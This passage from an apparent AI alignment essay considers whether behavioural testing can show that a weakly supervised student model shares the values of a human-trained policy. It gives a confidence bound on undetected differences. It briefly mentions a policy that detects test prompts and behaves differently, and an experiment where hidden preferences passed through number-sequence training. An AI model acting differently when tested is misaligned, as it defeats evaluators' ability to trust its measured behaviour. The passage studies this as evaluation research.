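Someone could object to this testing on the grounds that if the student and the policy trained on human labels behave alike across enough varied situations, it may make no practical difference whether they have the same values. A user who wants to know about the missing rent needs the policy to mention it, whatever produced the answer. Bhatia and colleagues take a related approach by defining a model's value on a topic by how often the model takes each stance.

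This objection is largely right. Defining values as dispositions that persist across wording, format and setting still defines them by behaviour, and the planted test measures only behaviour. Under this definition, two policies that behaved identically in every possible situation would have the same values.

The difficulty lies in deciding how many situations are enough, and which ones. Suppose that researchers compare two policies in 1,000 independent situations and find no important difference. They can be 95% confident that the rate of such differences is below

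$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

In a service with a million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 3,000 differences a day. The calculation also applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the test, so it doesn't cover an agent with new tools or a policy that detects test prompts and responds to them differently.

Knowing how a policy was trained can help researchers choose situations that a random sample would miss. The students in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment trained only on number sequences, and testing their arithmetic would have given the researchers no reason to ask about cats. They found the difference because they knew which animal the judge favoured. Nobody knows an ordinary weak teacher's preferences in advance, so the best place to start looking is the pairs it labels differently from people.
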